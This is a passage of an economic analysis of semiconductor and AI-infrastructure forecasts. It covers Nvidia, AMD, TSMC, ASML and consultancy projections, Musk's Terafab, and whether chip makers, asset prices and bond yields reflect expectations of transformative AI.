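A single gigawatt of Rubin systems can appear as $50 billion of data-centre spending in one forecast and up to $40 billion of Nvidia's sales in another. Adding the two would count the same chips twice. The cost per gigawatt also changes between estimates. OpenAI's 2024 study implied $20 billion a gigawatt, so $7 trillion would have bought 350 gigawatts. At Patel's 2026 figure of $50 billion, it would buy 140.

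| Speaker and date | Quantity measured | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su, June 2023 | AI accelerator sales in one year | $150bn in 2027 | Passed in 2025 |
| Su, December 2023 | AI accelerator sales in one year | $400bn in 2027 | Close in 2026 |
| Su, October 2024 | AI accelerator sales in one year | $500bn in 2028 | Likely in 2027 |
| Su, November 2025 | Sales of all data-centre computing chips in one year | $1tn in 2030 | Too early to judge |
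| Huang, February 2024 | Data-centre building, total over the period | $1tn by 2028 or 2029 | Probably passed in 2026 |
| Huang, March 2025 | Data-centre capex in one year | $1tn in 2028 | Too early to judge |
| Nvidia, August and November 2025 | AI infrastructure spending in one year | $3–4tn by 2030 | Too early to judge |
| Huang, October 2025 | Nvidia's sales of Blackwell and Rubin systems | $500bn over 2025 and 2026 | Nearly certain |
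| Huang, March 2026 | Nvidia's sales of Blackwell and Rubin systems | $1tn over 2025 to 2027 | Likely |
| Altman, September 2025 | Power capacity of new AI data centres | 1 gigawatt a week, no date | About 28 gigawatts announced or planned, through 2030 |

So far the chip leaders' forecasts have been too low or about right. Su's first forecast was out of date within six months and came true two years early. Comparing her earlier accelerator forecasts with her $1 trillion forecast overstates how much she changed her mind in 2025, because the $1 trillion also includes ordinary processors and networking chips.

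Huang's $500 billion figure, which covered Rubin and the previous generation, Blackwell, is the easiest to check. Press reports often called it an order book, though it included systems Nvidia had already delivered in 2025. Nvidia's total revenue from February 2025 to October 2026 was about $510 billion. If nine-tenths came from data centres, data-centre revenue was about $460 billion, with two months of 2026 left and sales running at more than $100 billion a quarter. The $1 trillion figure also looks likely to be met based on Nvidia's forecasts, which imply revenue of about $720 billion in the fiscal year to January 2028 alone.

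This record comes from a single boom, and Nvidia partly controls its own figures. It funds some of its customers, and it can turn a backlog into revenue only by persuading suppliers to expand. Publishing a large number helps Nvidia persuade them, encourages customers to order early, and supports its share price. In 2024 Huang had more reason to prefer a low number, since Altman was proposing to finance a new supply chain that might have helped Nvidia's rivals. The Times noted that the plan could also have let Nvidia make more chips, so Huang had a reason to support it too.

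Su gains from a large market because AMD has only a small part of it. A tenth of a $1 trillion market would bring AMD $100 billion a year, almost three times its total revenue in 2025.

### What banks and consultants forecast

Outside forecasters have also expected strong growth, but less than Nvidia has. *The semiconductor industry is showing restraint amid AI boom* (van Gerven, 2025) cites estimates from the bank UBS, which put AI capital spending at $225 billion in 2024 and $423 billion in 2025, and expected it to reach $572 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2030.

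In August 2025, Nvidia left unclear whether its figure of $3 trillion to $4 trillion was total spending for the rest of the decade or a yearly amount. UBS's forecast adds up to about $4.5 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which would be higher than Nvidia's figure if Nvidia had meant a total. In November, Nvidia's Colette Kress said the figure was annual, which makes it two to three times UBS's forecast for 2030. Spending would have to grow by 48 to 57 percent a year from UBS's 2025 figure to reach that level by 2030. The top of that range is about the growth rate TSMC gave for AI accelerators in January 2026.

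UBS had assumed that growth would slow from 88 percent in 2025 to 35 percent in 2026 and about 23 percent annually after that. Its forecast for 2026 already looks low compared with SemiAnalysis's figure of $600 billion for four American companies alone, though some of that was for ordinary cloud services.

The consultancy McKinsey forecast in 2022 that yearly chip sales would reach about $1 trillion by 2030. Bits&Chips reported that McKinsey raised its 2030 forecast to $2.3 trillion in September 2026. World chip sales were about $790 billion in 2025, so the new figure implies growth of 24 percent a year. In *Dr. Strange-AI-Guys, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Hutcheson guesses that growth will be 15 to 25 percent a year through 2035. He is an analyst at TechInsights, which sells research to chip companies.

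Much of this growth may come from higher prices, which don't require new fabs. Hutcheson says that sales of integrated circuits are growing by only 11 percent a year in constant dollars. If that continued for five years while sales in current dollars grew by 24 percent a year, revenue would almost triple but the quantity of chips would rise by less than 70 percent. A fab planner who used McKinsey's headline figure to estimate wafer demand would build far too much capacity.

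Outside forecasters also have interests, though weaker ones. McKinsey advises companies on whether to expand, and banks help finance expansion, so both benefit from a growing industry. An analyst who is wrong along with everyone else suffers less than one who is wrong alone. That encourages small, frequent revisions and may explain why forecasters raised their estimates as the boom progressed instead of anticipating it.

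### How suppliers answer

Chip companies have responded to claims of enormous growth mainly by dismissing them, asking for firm orders, building part of what the customer wants, or leaving the customer to build it.

A supplier loses nothing at first by dismissing a claim of enormous growth, as happened with Altman's in 2024, and suppliers have sometimes regretted believing such claims. In the late 1990s, telecoms executives said that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing about twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was only doubling each year, and companies that had built for the faster rate were left with a lot of unused optical fibre. But a supplier that dismisses an exaggerated claim can also miss the real growth behind it, and the shortage of N3 capacity at TSMC suggests that TSMC did.

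A supplier that asks for firm orders doesn't have to decide whether a customer's growth claims are true. Nvidia has backed its forecasts with $390 billion of commitments to suppliers, so they can expand even if they are less optimistic than Nvidia. Only customers with money or credit can make such commitments. OpenAI's wafer target was larger relative to its income than anything Nvidia has promised relative to its own, so a letter of intent from OpenAI is much less valuable to a memory maker than a contract with Nvidia.

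When large customers ask for more capacity, TSMC usually adds only part of what they want. In November 2025, Jensen Huang went to a TSMC sports event to ask Wei for more wafers. Van Gerven reported that TSMC was agreeing, but less aggressively than Huang wanted. TSMC then raised its capex by about half in 2026. But its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in April that revenue should keep growing faster than capex if TSMC did its job right, and that he expected no sudden surge in capex as a share of revenue. Under that rule, TSMC can spend more as its sales grow, but it can't build far ahead of them because of a customer's forecast.

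### Terafab

By November 2025, Elon Musk had suggested building his own fab. In 2026 he announced Terafab, a Texas project meant to secure computing for Tesla, SpaceX and his AI company xAI (Yu, 2026, *Inside Terafab*). His eventual target is a million wafers a month, about 70 percent of TSMC's total capacity.

Wei told shareholders in June that he would "only" say "good luck" to Musk and that the plan would take a long time, KrASIA reported. Leaving Musk to try shifts all the risk to him, but it could also create a competitor for TSMC. Tesla is a TSMC customer, and Intel, which was helping Musk, is both a customer and a rival.

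The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* put the planned manufacturing space at 100 million square feet and the initial investment at $16.8 billion, well under half of the $43 billion that a single large fab can cost. If each $43 billion fab made 100,000 wafers a month, making a million a month would take ten fabs and $430 billion, of which the initial investment would cover about 4 percent. As with TSMC's announcements for Arizona, the money committed so far is a better guide than the target.

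According to Chen (2026) in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*, TSMC confirmed on 15 October that it was discussing cooperation on Terafab, the first time either side had publicly acknowledged the talks. Wei said TSMC was exploring whether it could use capacity there and was open to different arrangements, but insisted that TSMC must run the fab, 张 reports. TSMC had also sent teams to Texas to look at sites of its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*.

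This resembles what Altman reportedly proposed in 2024, with other people paying and TSMC running production. But by 2026, demand for advanced chips exceeded supply, Musk's companies had large businesses of their own to use the chips, and the first stage was much smaller than 36 fabs. TSMC also risked losing the work to Intel if it refused.

TSMC and SpaceX have not said who would own the buildings and machines, and the owner would bear most of the loss if demand fell short. If the hypothetical $20 billion fab stood idle, its owner would lose $3.5 billion a year in depreciation, while an operator that paid only for staff and upkeep would lose $500 million a year. If SpaceX paid for the plant, TSMC could therefore gain capacity with much less financial risk than usual. TSMC would also keep its manufacturing methods to itself and have a say in how quickly a potential rival to its own fabs grew.

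Musk would get an experienced operator, and few people know how to run an advanced fab. But he would still depend on TSMC, whose limited supply had led him to propose Terafab. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain saw the October call as TSMC openly asserting its bargaining power. Even with TSMC's help, Terafab would do little to ease the present shortage. Based on Wei's estimates of how long it takes to build a fab and raise its output, a plant begun in August 2026 would reach full volume between 2029 and 2031.

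## Does the industry plan for transformative AI?

Altman and Musk have asked for chip capacity on a scale that would make sense if AI were about to transform the economy. It is harder to tell whether chip makers expect that too, because they would be building fabs in 2026 whether they were preparing for explosive economic growth or responding to a strong market.

A chip company that planned for transformative AI would leave some evidence of it. The company might describe a scenario in which AI does much of the work people do now, and estimate how many chips that would take. It would spend well ahead of its orders, since demand could multiply while a fab was under construction. It would also own some capacity that would make a profit only if growth exploded, and would lose money in an ordinary good year. Owning such capacity would be the strongest evidence, because ordinary optimism about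 sales could explain the other signs.

### What chip leaders say they expect

In its prepared remarks to investors in January, July and October 2026, TSMC didn't forecast automated labour or mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In January and July, it listed AI as one of three "megatrends", together with 5G and high-performance computing.

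C.C. Wei went further when he answered questions. In January he said that AI demand looked "endless", though he had just admitted that he didn't know how many good years the industry would have. In July he told TSMC's investors that a new industry was emerging that would affect cars, humanoid robots and every other business. He was describing a large change, but one well short of an industrial revolution. Smartphones also created a new industry, and the world economy kept growing at about its usual rate.

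As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang came closer to forecasting AGI. At Stanford University in March 2024, he said that within about five years AI would pass any test a human can pass, and that this would be AGI by some definitions. In October 2025 he told a conference in Washington that AI does work itself, unlike earlier software, which gave workers better tools. On that view, Nvidia's customers can sell to the whole world economy, not just the software market. Huang had a commercial interest in this view because Nvidia was selling chips to those customers.

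Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank controls the chip designer Arm, is the most explicit believer in transformative AI near the supply chain. In 2024 he predicted that AI would be 10,000 times smarter than people within ten years, and he has directed SoftBank's investments toward that goal. SoftBank invests in data centres and AI developers, but it doesn't run fabs.

Companies that do make chips or chip-making machines have published much more ordinary forecasts:

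| Company | Quantity forecast | Period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Its own sales | 2025 to 2030 | 6% to 13% |
| TSMC | Its total revenue | 2024 to 2029 | nearly 25% |
| SK Hynix | Market for high-bandwidth memory | 2025 to 2030 | about 30% |
| Micron | Market for high-bandwidth memory | 2025 to 2028 | about 40% |
| TSMC | Its revenue from AI accelerators | 2024 to 2029 | mid-to-high 50s percent |

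All of these forecasts date from January 2026 or earlier, and several already look too low. But they show what the companies expected when they planned much of the capacity now under construction. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year and TSMC grew by 25 percent, TSMC would shrink relative to the economy.

ASML's forecast is the closest the industry has to a published set of scenarios. Its highest case for 2030 revenue, €60 billion, is only 36 percent above its lowest, €44 billion. A company that included transformative AI among its scenarios would have needed a much wider range. Even an ordinary AI boom brought ASML to the bottom of its 2030 range four years early.

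Executives' silence about AGI is weaker evidence than the numbers. They speak carefully on earnings calls, and one who privately gave AGI a one-in-five chance by 2030 would gain little by telling investors. A headline forecast also describes the case the company thinks most likely, so it could leave out a contingency plan for much higher demand.

### Spending that ordinary growth can justify

Companies' spending is harder to disguise than their plans. TSMC's capital spending has kept pace with its sales throughout the boom, staying at about a third of revenue. If TSMC were building far ahead of sales, that share should have jumped.

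We can also roughly estimate how much growth TSMC needs to make its spending worthwhile. From 2021 to 2025, it spent $167 billion on capex, while its yearly revenue rose by $76 billion, from about $46 billion in 2020 to $122 billion in 2025. Each extra dollar of yearly revenue therefore took about $2.20 of capex. At that rate, the $62 billion TSMC plans to spend in 2026 has to bring in another $28 billion a year, or 16 percent of its 2026 revenue.

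Some of the earlier spending went into fabs that had not opened by the end of 2025. Excluding those fabs raises the growth TSMC needs to about 22 percent. Accounting for price increases lowers it, because they raised revenue without any new machines. In either case, one year of growth at half the 2026 rate would fill the new capacity. TSMC would benefit greatly from transformative AI but does not need it to keep its fabs full.

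TSMC could afford to invest for higher demand than it is planning for. Its cash and marketable securities grew from $98 billion at the end of 2025 to $126 billion in September 2026, according to 张's transcript of the October call. That is about two years of capex at the 2026 rate, and it accumulated while TSMC was spending more than ever and raising its dividend. Spending more would not get TSMC many more machines for 2027, because equipment is scarce. But a company that expected demand to explode around 2029 could pay ASML and its suppliers to expand faster, or put up more empty fab buildings, whereas TSMC has kept the money.

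TSMC's schedule for adopting new technology also looks ordinary. Wei said in October that the company would start using ASML's high-NA machines in 2030, when he expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. He was unconcerned that some competitors would use it sooner. If TSMC thought that advanced chips would be worth several times as much in 2029, it would make little sense to wait another year to save on machine costs.

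TSMC has shown signs of a bolder attitude, though. Wei also said in October that the company had no intention of leaving business to others, and it has dropped its old rule against adding capacity to a node that has reached its target. Investment banks expect TSMC's capex to keep rising in 2027, and Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion. That would be 37 percent more than in 2026, compared with growth of about 52 percent in 2026. Even in this optimistic forecast, spending growth slows at about the time a plan for explosive growth would require it to accelerate.

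Nvidia has committed further ahead of its sales than TSMC has, agreeing to $390 billion of purchases. Even so, it needs only two more years of fast growth to use them. The commitments that would be hardest to meet without something like AGI are those of AI developers, above all OpenAI, and of the companies that lend to them or build for them.

### How close ordinary plans come to AI 2027

Chip companies may be supplying enough computing power for very fast AI progress without expecting it to happen. The best-known scenario of such progress is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and then make progress far faster than people could alone.

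*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the source of the scenario's estimates of computing power, projects that the world's stock will grow by a factor of about 2.25 each year. The stock is measured in H100-equivalents, which express the processing speed of every AI chip in units of Nvidia's H100.

TSMC forecasts revenue and not computing power, but the two are linked:

growth in new computing power = growth in revenue × growth in computing power per dollar of revenue.

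For the first factor, 57 percent is a reasonable reading of TSMC's "mid-to-high fifties". The second is less certain. Patel says that Nvidia triples or quadruples its chips' performance every two years while raising the price by 50 to 100 percent, so a dollar buys between 1.2 and 1.6 times as much computing as it did the year before. He also thinks the H100's rent would normally have halved between 2024 and 2026, which implies a figure of 1.4, in the middle of that range.

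These figures are based on what cloud companies pay Nvidia, but the calculation needs computing power per dollar paid to TSMC. Data from 2025 can serve as a check. TSMC's revenue from accelerators rose from about $13 billion in 2024, close to 15 percent of its total, to about $22 billion in 2025, a high-teens percentage of a larger total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the world installed 2.7 times as much new AI computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Dividing that growth by the growth in TSMC's accelerator revenue suggests that computing power per TSMC dollar rose by a factor of about 1.6.

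*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, found the same 1.6-fold yearly improvement in performance per chip from 2019 to 2025. But newer chips use more silicon and more expensive packaging, so TSMC earns more on each one. The long-run gain per dollar is probably less than 1.6-fold a year.

The next table combines each estimate with 57 percent revenue growth. The last column shows the world's projected stock of AI computing power at the end of 2027 as a multiple of the stock at the end of 2025. The calculation uses Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025 and does not subtract retired chips.

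| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Growth in new computing power per year | Stock at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.9 times | 4.7 |
| 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 5.7 |
| 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 6.8 |
| *AI 2027*, for comparison | – | 5.1 |

TSMC's January forecast thus implies about as much computing power as *AI 2027* assumes. The actual amount may be larger, since Wei said in October that growth in accelerator revenue "probably will be higher" than the forecast. According to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026), he added that TSMC's measure leaves out ordinary server processors, which AI agents also need.

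Actual sales have also kept pace. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 became widely available. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

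TSMC does not necessarily share the scenario's view of AI. Dean forecast computing power by studying bottlenecks in the supply chain, so he started from what chip companies seemed likely to make. His forecast doesn't depend on the AI Futures Project's other predictions, as Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* points out. The scenario's extraordinary speed comes from AI systems that improve AI research, and it requires only an ordinary boom in chips. If the AI Futures Project is right about that, TSMC could supply the chips for AGI without believing in it.

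The industry's plans and forecasts of transformative AI could diverge after 2027. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that AI computing would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031, a later forecast that builds on the same work, gives a lower estimate, mainly because the supply of EUV machines is limited. It estimates that AI computing power now grows about 2.2 times a year, down from 3.4 times in the past, and that growth will slow to 1.25 times a year by 2031.

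If annual growth fell in equal steps from 2.2 times in 2026 to 1.25 times in 2031, the stock would grow about 24-fold over those six years. At a constant 2.2 times, it would grow more than 110-fold. The difference would matter if people wanted AI to do most office work in 2031, but it would not affect AI researchers in 2027. How sharply growth slows will depend on how many machines ASML makes after 2028, which the company had not decided by October 2026.

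### What prices imply about AGI

Investors bet their own money on their expectations, so prices might reveal beliefs that executives don't disclose. David Cahn, a venture capitalist, tried this approach in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025). He argued that only AGI could justify the data centres companies were proposing, which then totalled 100 or even 250 gigawatts. He imagined a "market-implied AGI probability" that rose with capital spending, and said it was diverging from the probability that scientists would give.

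Cahn did not put a number on this probability, but the price of computing gives some idea of what it might be. In the Patel interview, host Dwarkesh Patel noted that by some estimates an H100 performs about as many operations a second as a human brain. If it could do the work of an employee who produces $100,000 a year, it would be worth about $11 for every hour of the year. Running day and night, it could work more than four times as many hours as a person and be worth more still. In early 2026, AI developers were paying up to $2.40 an hour for an H100 on two- to three-year contracts.

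Suppose the price is an average of what the chip is worth with and without AGI, weighted by probability. Then

probability of AGI = (price − ordinary value) ÷ (value with AGI − ordinary value).

If an H100 would be worth $1 an hour without AGI, which Patel thought normal for its age, a price of $2.40 implies a probability of AGI of about 14 percent. If the shortage alone had raised the chip's value without AGI to $2, the implied probability falls to about 4 percent, and if the shortage had raised it to $2.40, the probability is zero. The estimate depends almost entirely on this value, which nobody can observe. The chip's value with AGI is also uncertain, because millions of chips doing the same work would push down the price of that work.

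Cahn's argument has the same weakness. Capital spending implies a belief in AGI only to the extent that ordinary AI cannot pay for it. One reader replied to him that even a single 3 percent rise in productivity would be worth more than $3 trillion a year in a world economy of about $110 trillion. Most of that would go to the businesses that use AI and their customers rather than to data centre owners, but it shows how much an ordinary technology could bring in. Cahn put ChatGPT's revenue at about $12 billion a year. By November 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion.

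Cahn also thought researchers' forecasts for AGI were getting later, but that is out of date. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026.

### Interest rates and bond yields

Bond prices offer a broader test. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, argue that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. People who fear that AI will kill everyone also have less reason to save, because they may not live to spend the money. With fewer savers, borrowers have to pay more. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

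interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption,

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1 percent, γ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent.

A chance of explosive growth raises the interest rate. Using the same values, the table below shows the yearly rate on a ten-year bond for different probabilities that growth jumps to 30 percent a year after five years.

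| Probability of explosive growth | Ten-year interest rate after inflation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 16.3% |

Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2 percent in 2024 and 2025. On this simple model, a yield that low all but rules out the possibility that investors saw a 50 percent chance of explosive growth. They could still have seen a 10 percent chance, because that would add only 0.8 of a percentage point, which is small compared with the other influences on interest rates.

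The formula also assumes that investors will share in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would lower interest rates. A chip company also doesn't have to agree with the bond market. TSMC knows more than most bond traders about its customers' plans, though probably not about how soon AI will be able to replace workers.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) measured how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect faster growth, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks, with the largest drop in long-term bonds. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot explain all of the drop.

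In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the fall means that investors expected slower consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. A release could have that effect if the new AI model was less impressive than investors had feared or hoped. The study covers a limited number of releases, and other news moved bond prices in the same weeks. But its results don't support the idea that investors became more confident of transformative AI with each new model.

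Chip stocks fell in the autumn of 2026 just as some forecasters became more confident. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. According to Reuters, investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. Any of these worries could lower a chip maker's share price without changing investors' expectations for AI itself.

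Suppose investors think a chip company would be worth 80 in an ordinary market and 480 in an AI explosion, and they give the explosion a 10 percent chance. They would then value the company at 120. If the share price fell by a quarter, reducing that value to 90, investors could now think the explosion only 2.5 percent likely. Or they could still think it 10 percent likely but expect new taxes or limits on construction to cut the company's value in that case to 180.

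### Why building says little about belief

It is similarly hard to tell what managers believe from how much capacity they build. The hypothetical chip maker with a critical ratio of 0.6 built for ordinary demand even though it saw a 10 percent chance of an enormous boom, and it would have done the same at any probability below 40 percent. Someone who sees only its fabs cannot tell whether its managers think transformative AI is impossible or has a one-in-three chance of happening.

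An AI developer can expect transformative AI and still buy computing power cautiously. Dwarkesh Patel argued that Dario Amodei's statements were inconsistent, because it made no sense for Anthropic to be careful about buying computing power if a "data center of geniuses" was two to five years away and would earn trillions of dollars. But uncertainty about the date could explain Amodei's caution. A developer that rents enough computing power for the revenue it expects in 2028 may be bankrupt by 2029 if that revenue doesn't arrive until 2030. If one of the most prominent believers in AGI buys cautiously, caution at TSMC is poor evidence that its managers don't believe in AGI.

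Heavy investment is just as hard to interpret. TSMC raised its capital spending by about half in 2026, but its sales were growing by 44 percent and it was turning away orders, so even a company that gave no thought to AGI would have expanded.

A company's small, cheap preparations for an unlikely boom could be more informative, because their value depends on how large that boom might be. TSMC has made some. In January it said it had just bought a second large plot of land in Arizona, partly to give itself more flexibility if AI demand stayed strong. It has set no firm schedule for the $100 billion it added to its Arizona plans in July, so it can speed up or slow down that investment.

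Even these options are fairly modest, and they are consistent with a long, ordinary boom. By December TSMC had announced about $365 billion of investment in the United States, about six years of capex at the 2026 rate. If demand for computing multiplied tenfold in three years, the whole programme would be far too small. ASML's second campus in Eindhoven also gives it the option to grow further, but it is planning for increases of about 30 percent a year.

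The most direct evidence of planning for transformative AI would be an internal document that describes a scenario in which AI replaces workers, with a probability and a number of fabs. TSMC doesn't publish the range of outcomes it considers. If it has such a scenario, the scenario has had no clear effect on its spending.

### If AGI arrives before the fabs

In November 2026, everyone who worked on the AI Futures Project's update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is limited evidence for forecasts about the whole economy.

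A foundry that approved a new fab immediately after the update would get its first chips in 2029 or 2030. If the forecast is right, the chips that exist when transformative AI arrives will come almost entirely from fabs that companies planned for other reasons. If transformative AI instead takes until 2040, chip companies may not need a special plan, because they could expand year by year as AI earned more. Planning ahead matters most if AI's abilities or earnings jump suddenly in the early 2030s. A fab approved in 2027 would be ready in time to help, but a company that waited for orders could not build fast enough.

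AGI could help with this problem by speeding up the office work of building fabs. It could draw up plans, prepare permit applications, schedule contractors and search for the causes of defects. But much of the delay is physical. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. A wafer goes through thousands of steps and can take months to become finished chips, and a small change at one step may cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Engineers have to run real wafers, measure them, adjust the machines and run more. Some faults appear only at high volume.

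Suppose a fab takes 30 months to complete: 10 months for design, permits and planning, and 20 for construction, installation and test production. AI that does the first stage ten times as fast saves nine months, cutting the total to 21 months. AI that does it instantly saves only one more month. Each fab would be ready sooner, but a foundry could not equip more fabs per year. That number depends on the supply of machines, whose mirrors Zeiss would still have to polish.

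Machines already carry and process wafers in advanced fabs with little human labour, which limits how much robots would help. People mostly maintain and repair the equipment, and a robot's mistake in that work could ruin a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so foundries would probably test robots for months before trusting them with it.

This argument is weaker over longer periods. AGI could design a simpler lithography machine, or simulate a manufacturing process well enough to replace many of the test wafers. Customers earning trillions could also pay for dozens of fabs at once and for larger factories at ASML and Zeiss. Each fab would take nearly as long to build as before, but far more would open in the same year. The first large group of fabs might open three to five years after AGI, if suppliers of machines and optics expanded first.

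AI could also get more out of existing chips. Patel says that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, is much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run. If AI researchers made software twice as efficient, it would be like doubling the world's stock of AI chips without building any new fabs.

The stock of AI chips is growing quickly in any case. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. If one H100 could do as much work per hour as one person, which is a very rough guess, those TPUs running day and night could do the work of nearly 9 million full-time employees. Google needed the TPUs for ordinary AI products, and TSMC made the chips because it had an order for them.
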